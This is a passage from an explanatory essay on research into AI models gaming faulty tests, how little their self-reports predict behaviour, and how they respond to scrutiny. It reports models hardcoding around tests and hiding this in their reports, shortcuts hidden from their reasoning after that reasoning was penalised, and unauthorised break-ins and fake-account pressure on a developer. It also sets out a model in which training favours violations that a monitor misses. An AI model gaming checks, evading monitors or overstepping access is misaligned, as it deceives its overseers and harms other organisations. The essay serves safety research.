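Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured 12 model versions from six laboratories on nine tests of behaviour, including one on gaming, and tried to predict the conditions in which each model would misbehave most. On the gaming test, a model's rate correlated at 0.89 with the average rate of the other models. Predictions from an AI analyst that read the model's own record in other conditions correlated at only 0.48. Knowing the task is therefore more useful than knowing the model for predicting where a model will game.

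They estimate that only about 10% of the reliable variation between conditions in the gaming test was specific to the individual model. In tests of whether agents follow policies, the figure was as high as 97%, so models differ much more in some kinds of conduct than in others. These figures don't measure how much each model games overall, because correlations don't depend on averages. Gemini and the two Claude models faced the same 20 faulty tests, and one of the three gamed all of them while the other two gamed none.

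Good predictions seem to require a close match between the test and the later situation. *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI simulated the use of its models before release, with about 1.3 million conversations, and that its predictions of how often they would misbehave were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If it predicted one case in 1,000 messages, the true rate might be one in 670 or one in 1,500. Blandfort and Pawar were much less successful at predicting behaviour from newly invented scenarios based on a description of each test. For gaming, behaviour in these scenarios had a correlation of −0.15 with behaviour on the real test. The two results aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI was predicting overall rates and Blandfort and Pawar were ranking conditions. But they suggest that a test can look similar to people without being similar for the model.

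The wording of the instructions can matter as much as the task. When Ozer and Nti added a short instruction saying that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable, gaming disappeared in all 280 episodes, including DeepSeek's. In *BAITBENCH*, a prompt asking for valid results reduced gaming by only 6 percentage points on average, and gaming by the same DeepSeek model rose by 8 points. A rule that says how to handle a specific conflict may work better than a general reminder.

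Even the position of a sentence in a conversation can change a model's answers. Ozer and Nti asked the models to choose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, a standard measure of impatience. In people, the results are stable enough over a year to count as a trait. A sentence about being under pressure multiplied the models' impatience by 2.8 in a new conversation and by 12.6 when it followed their first set of answers. Ozer and Nti think the models responded to the repeated question as if it were a request for a different answer.

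Failure may also encourage gaming. Among the three models in the main study that gamed, repeated failure and criticism raised the rate from 68% to 86%, while a threat to shut the model down made no difference. This comparison was exploratory, and the planned test, which combined both kinds of pressure, was not significant after correction for multiple testing. *Breaking Bad* (2026), which followed up evidence that people cheat when they miss their goals, provides some support. It identified a pattern in models' activations linked to things going badly, without using any examples of gaming. Repeated failures strengthened this pattern, and experiments that altered it directly found that it helped cause gaming.

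Sabotage is a much more distant kind of misconduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's new model tried to game its grading in rare cases during training, but did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that Google designed to tempt it. That fits the human pattern, in which most people who commit a minor offence never commit a serious one. It is limited evidence against a link, because a model that seldom games its grading might not be expected to sabotage anything even if the two tendencies were related. To test for a link properly, researchers would have to measure both behaviours in many unrelated models, which none of these studies did.

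### What models say about themselves

In several of the human studies, people's stated views were a poor guide to their honesty, but questionnaires had some predictive value. Honesty-Humility scores, for instance, correlated at roughly 0.27 with lying for money. Models' descriptions of themselves seem to predict their behavior even less well.

Before the programming tasks, Ozer and Nti described awkward situations at work to the same seven models and asked whether they would take a shortcut, such as marking a failing test as skipped. Speaking for themselves, the models chose the shortcut only once in 700 answers. After an instruction to imagine having human impulses, they chose it 64 times in another 700. GPT-5.6, Kimi and both Claude models never chose it. Two of those four gamed most of the programming tasks and the other two gamed none. Almost all the answers in favour of shortcuts came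 from DeepSeek and Qwen, which gamed the tasks less often than GPT-5.6. Across the combinations of model and pressure, the models' answers were unrelated to their behaviour on the programming tasks (a rank correlation of 0.08).

Blandfort and Pawar found the same across their nine tests. Models' predictions of their own behaviour correlated with their actual behaviour at 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but it was just as high (0.28) when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves. Naming the model mainly made the answers more flattering, with models estimating their own rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's.

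*The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that giving a model a persona changed how it described its personality but had little or no consistent effect on its behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares models' ratings of themselves with people's ratings of them. For nine leading models, the two sets of ratings were unrelated or went in opposite directions on every characteristic except wordiness.

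Someone who lies about having cheated usually remembers doing it, but a model may have no such record. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models' answers reflect a general picture of AI assistants, learned from text about them. Unusual training may produce exceptions. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models made misaligned by fine-tuning show some awareness of their misalignment, and that this awareness changes when further training corrects them.

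The reasoning a model writes while it works is more informative than its final report. In 97% of the gamed episodes, Ozer and Nti's judges found that the model's reasoning showed it had recognised the conflict between the test and the specification. In 34%, the model wrote in its reasoning that its own approach was a hack, hardcoding or cheating. The final report clearly explained the conflict in only 30%.

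### Behaviour under scrutiny

The Chinese judges who had plagiarised showed little favouritism in livestreamed trials. Ozer and Nti's note about an auditor had a less consistent effect on AI models. It cut Kimi's gaming by more than half and GPT-5.6's by about a fifth, but made almost no difference to DeepSeek and Qwen, and none to Gemini. Across the main study's five models, the overall effect was not statistically significant after correction. Unlike a courtroom camera, the note was only a sentence in the instructions, and a model might treat it as a threat, as a hint about what the user wants or as irrelevant.

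A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and the Institute both found it the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or greater awareness of being evaluated. If awareness was the reason, good test results may not carry over to ordinary use.

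Google's account of Argon includes an accident that shows how scrutiny can make gaming harder to see. In a separate training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

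*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details of the run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Signs of gaming in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If the number of gamed solutions rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and those whose reasoning did not mention gaming rose from 11 to 46. Those whose reasoning did mention it fell only from 89 to 80, so that reasoning probably also contained fewer incriminating words. In a comparable run where the process that applied the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, such mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline.

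Students who kept their plagiarism just under the university's limit also changed what the check measured more than the plagiarism it was meant to prevent. They presumably did so on purpose, but the model needed no plan, because training made reasoning that avoided the penalty more likely. Chinese students copied about 12% less after universities introduced the software, whereas gaming in Google's run increased.

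### Where models differ from people

Every copy of a model has the same flaws, whereas a flaw in one employee usually stays with that employee. Suppose a company hires 1,000 people, each with an independent 5% chance of being seriously dishonest. It should expect about 50 dishonest employees and would almost never get more than 80. If it instead runs 1,000 copies of a model that has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, the expected number is still 50, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000. Because the copies are all flawed or all sound, the company can't rely on honest copies to notice what dishonest ones are doing.

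Training can also reward gaming directly and at great scale. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns rewards for completing its mission and penalties when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule earns *V*, respecting it earns *C*, and the monitor catches a violation with probability *m* and imposes a penalty *F*, training favours violations when

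V − mF > C.

An agent might earn 10 for breaking a rule and 6 for respecting it, with a penalty of 20 if a monitor catches the violation. If the monitor catches 25% of violations, breaking the rule earns an average of 5, so training favours compliance. If the agent learns to avoid the monitor and is caught only 15% of the time, breaking the rule earns an average of 7, so training favours violations. Baum concludes that more training can make an agent less safe. A student faces similar incentives, but a good mark for a copied essay does not directly change the student's habits.

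People who copy in an exam generally know that it is forbidden, but a model may not see its act as forbidden, or may have good reason to think it harmless. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the open internet. Such exercises require a model to break into systems, so the break-in alone is weak evidence of how the model would treat a system it believed was real. Evidence of what the model noticed during the exercise would be more useful.

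Investigators can examine much more of a model's conduct than an employer could examine of an employee's. For the same assessment, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other incidents as serious as the four. Dividing four by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate, because most of those transcripts probably offered no opportunity for a break-in. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents in that search, or one in 47,000, and missed the fourth because it had overlooked a set of transcripts.

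Independent models are also harder to count than independent people. Models from one laboratory share much of their training, so the two Claude models that never gamed a task are closer to one finding than two. If the tendencies of two such models correlate at 0.8, testing both gives about as much information as testing 2/(1 + 0.8), or 1.1, unrelated models. Blandfort and Pawar's 12 versions represent only nine distinct models, because they tested three both with and without extended reasoning.

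Observers also can't assume that a laboratory's next model will behave like its last. Claude Opus 4.6 gamed most in *BAITBENCH* and Kimi K2.5 gamed least, but on Ozer and Nti's tasks the later Claude models never gamed and Kimi K3 usually did. The different tasks might explain this reversal, but successive models sold under one product name clearly have less continuity than a person does over time.

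### Why gaming could be a serious warning

Gaming can do serious harm even if an agent's character doesn't change. Ozer and Nti describe an incident in July 2026 in which agents taking part in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation reached the public internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for ways to improve their scores. This was the same kind of act as writing code to satisfy a faulty test, but by agents with more ability and access. Predicting it from smaller cases of gaming is a prediction from one situation to a similar one, which is the kind that worked best for people. It doesn't require assuming that an agent that cheats is wicked in general.

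Baum's analysis explains why the similarity might hold. If training rewards a model for treating rules as obstacles whenever a violation is likely to go unnoticed, the model may treat them that way in any task where it pursues a goal. Separate safety training might not help, because a model that can tell the two kinds of training apart could learn to respect rules only in the contexts where safety training took place. The argument is about incentives, so it shows that this could happen but not how often it does.

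Concealment is another reason for concern. In 34% of the gamed episodes in Ozer and Nti's study, the model recognised the conflict in its reasoning but left it out of its report or misrepresented the code. For Gemini the figure was 82%. The contradictory instructions may excuse the code, but they don't explain why the model didn't tell the user. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe more serious deception in simulations, where leading models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Their case studies show that such behaviour is possible, but they don't show that the models that game most are the most likely to do it.

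Evaluators already take gaming into account. In a March 2026 review of the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluation group METR (2026) wrote that its results on programming tasks informed its impressions of recent models' "cheating propensities".

### Why it could be a narrow fault

After a short clarification about the specification, gaming fell to zero in all the models that Ozer and Nti tested. A clarification should not have that effect on a model with a general disposition to deceive. The simplest explanation is that the original instructions rewarded passing every test but also included a requirement incompatible with doing so, and the models prioritized the tests. People whose manager gives them contradictory orders also have to disobey one of them, and we would not normally call that dishonest unless they hid it.

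Some models did not hide their gaming. Kimi and Qwen each gamed 69% of their episodes, but Kimi clearly explained the conflict in 84% of those cases, compared with 36% for Qwen. Judged by gaming rate alone, the two would have seemed equally trustworthy. Commenters on the blog post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* debate a related defence, that current models generally admit their mistakes when asked directly. Ozer and Nti's models were writing reports and nobody questioned them afterwards, so their failure to disclose gaming does not refute that defence.

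Models tend to game the same tasks, so gaming is also evidence about the tasks. A badly written test that five of seven models exploit needs fixing, whatever the models' characters. And in the training experiments, some models learned to game almost everything without becoming more harmful elsewhere.

Developers can also reduce gaming. Cawley reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is welcome if it reflects better behaviour in general. But if gaming was a narrow fault, neither the fault nor its removal is much evidence about the rest of the models' conduct. Developers may also have trained away only the gaming that tests can detect. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that it is hard to know whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment tests themselves.

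### What current tests can rule out

Developers face this uncertainty when they decide whether a model is safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates pervasive misalignment from misalignment that depends on context, much as psychologists separate broad traits from local ones. Anthropic considers severe, unknown pervasive misalignment very unlikely, and relies partly on safeguards to limit harm from the context-dependent kind. It acknowledges that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

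METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

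The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR says nothing was redacted and its conclusions did not change.

By METR's reasoning, how much a model's good behaviour should reassure anyone depends partly on how capable the model is. A limited model that games its tests can do only limited damage, whatever its disposition. That reassurance does not apply to a much more capable successor, even if both models behave identically on the old tests.

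More tests of the same kind would only partly fill the gap. If a model passes all of *n* independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 passes, the rate could still be 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million similar tasks. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same when it recognises a test. METR was least able to check these two assumptions.
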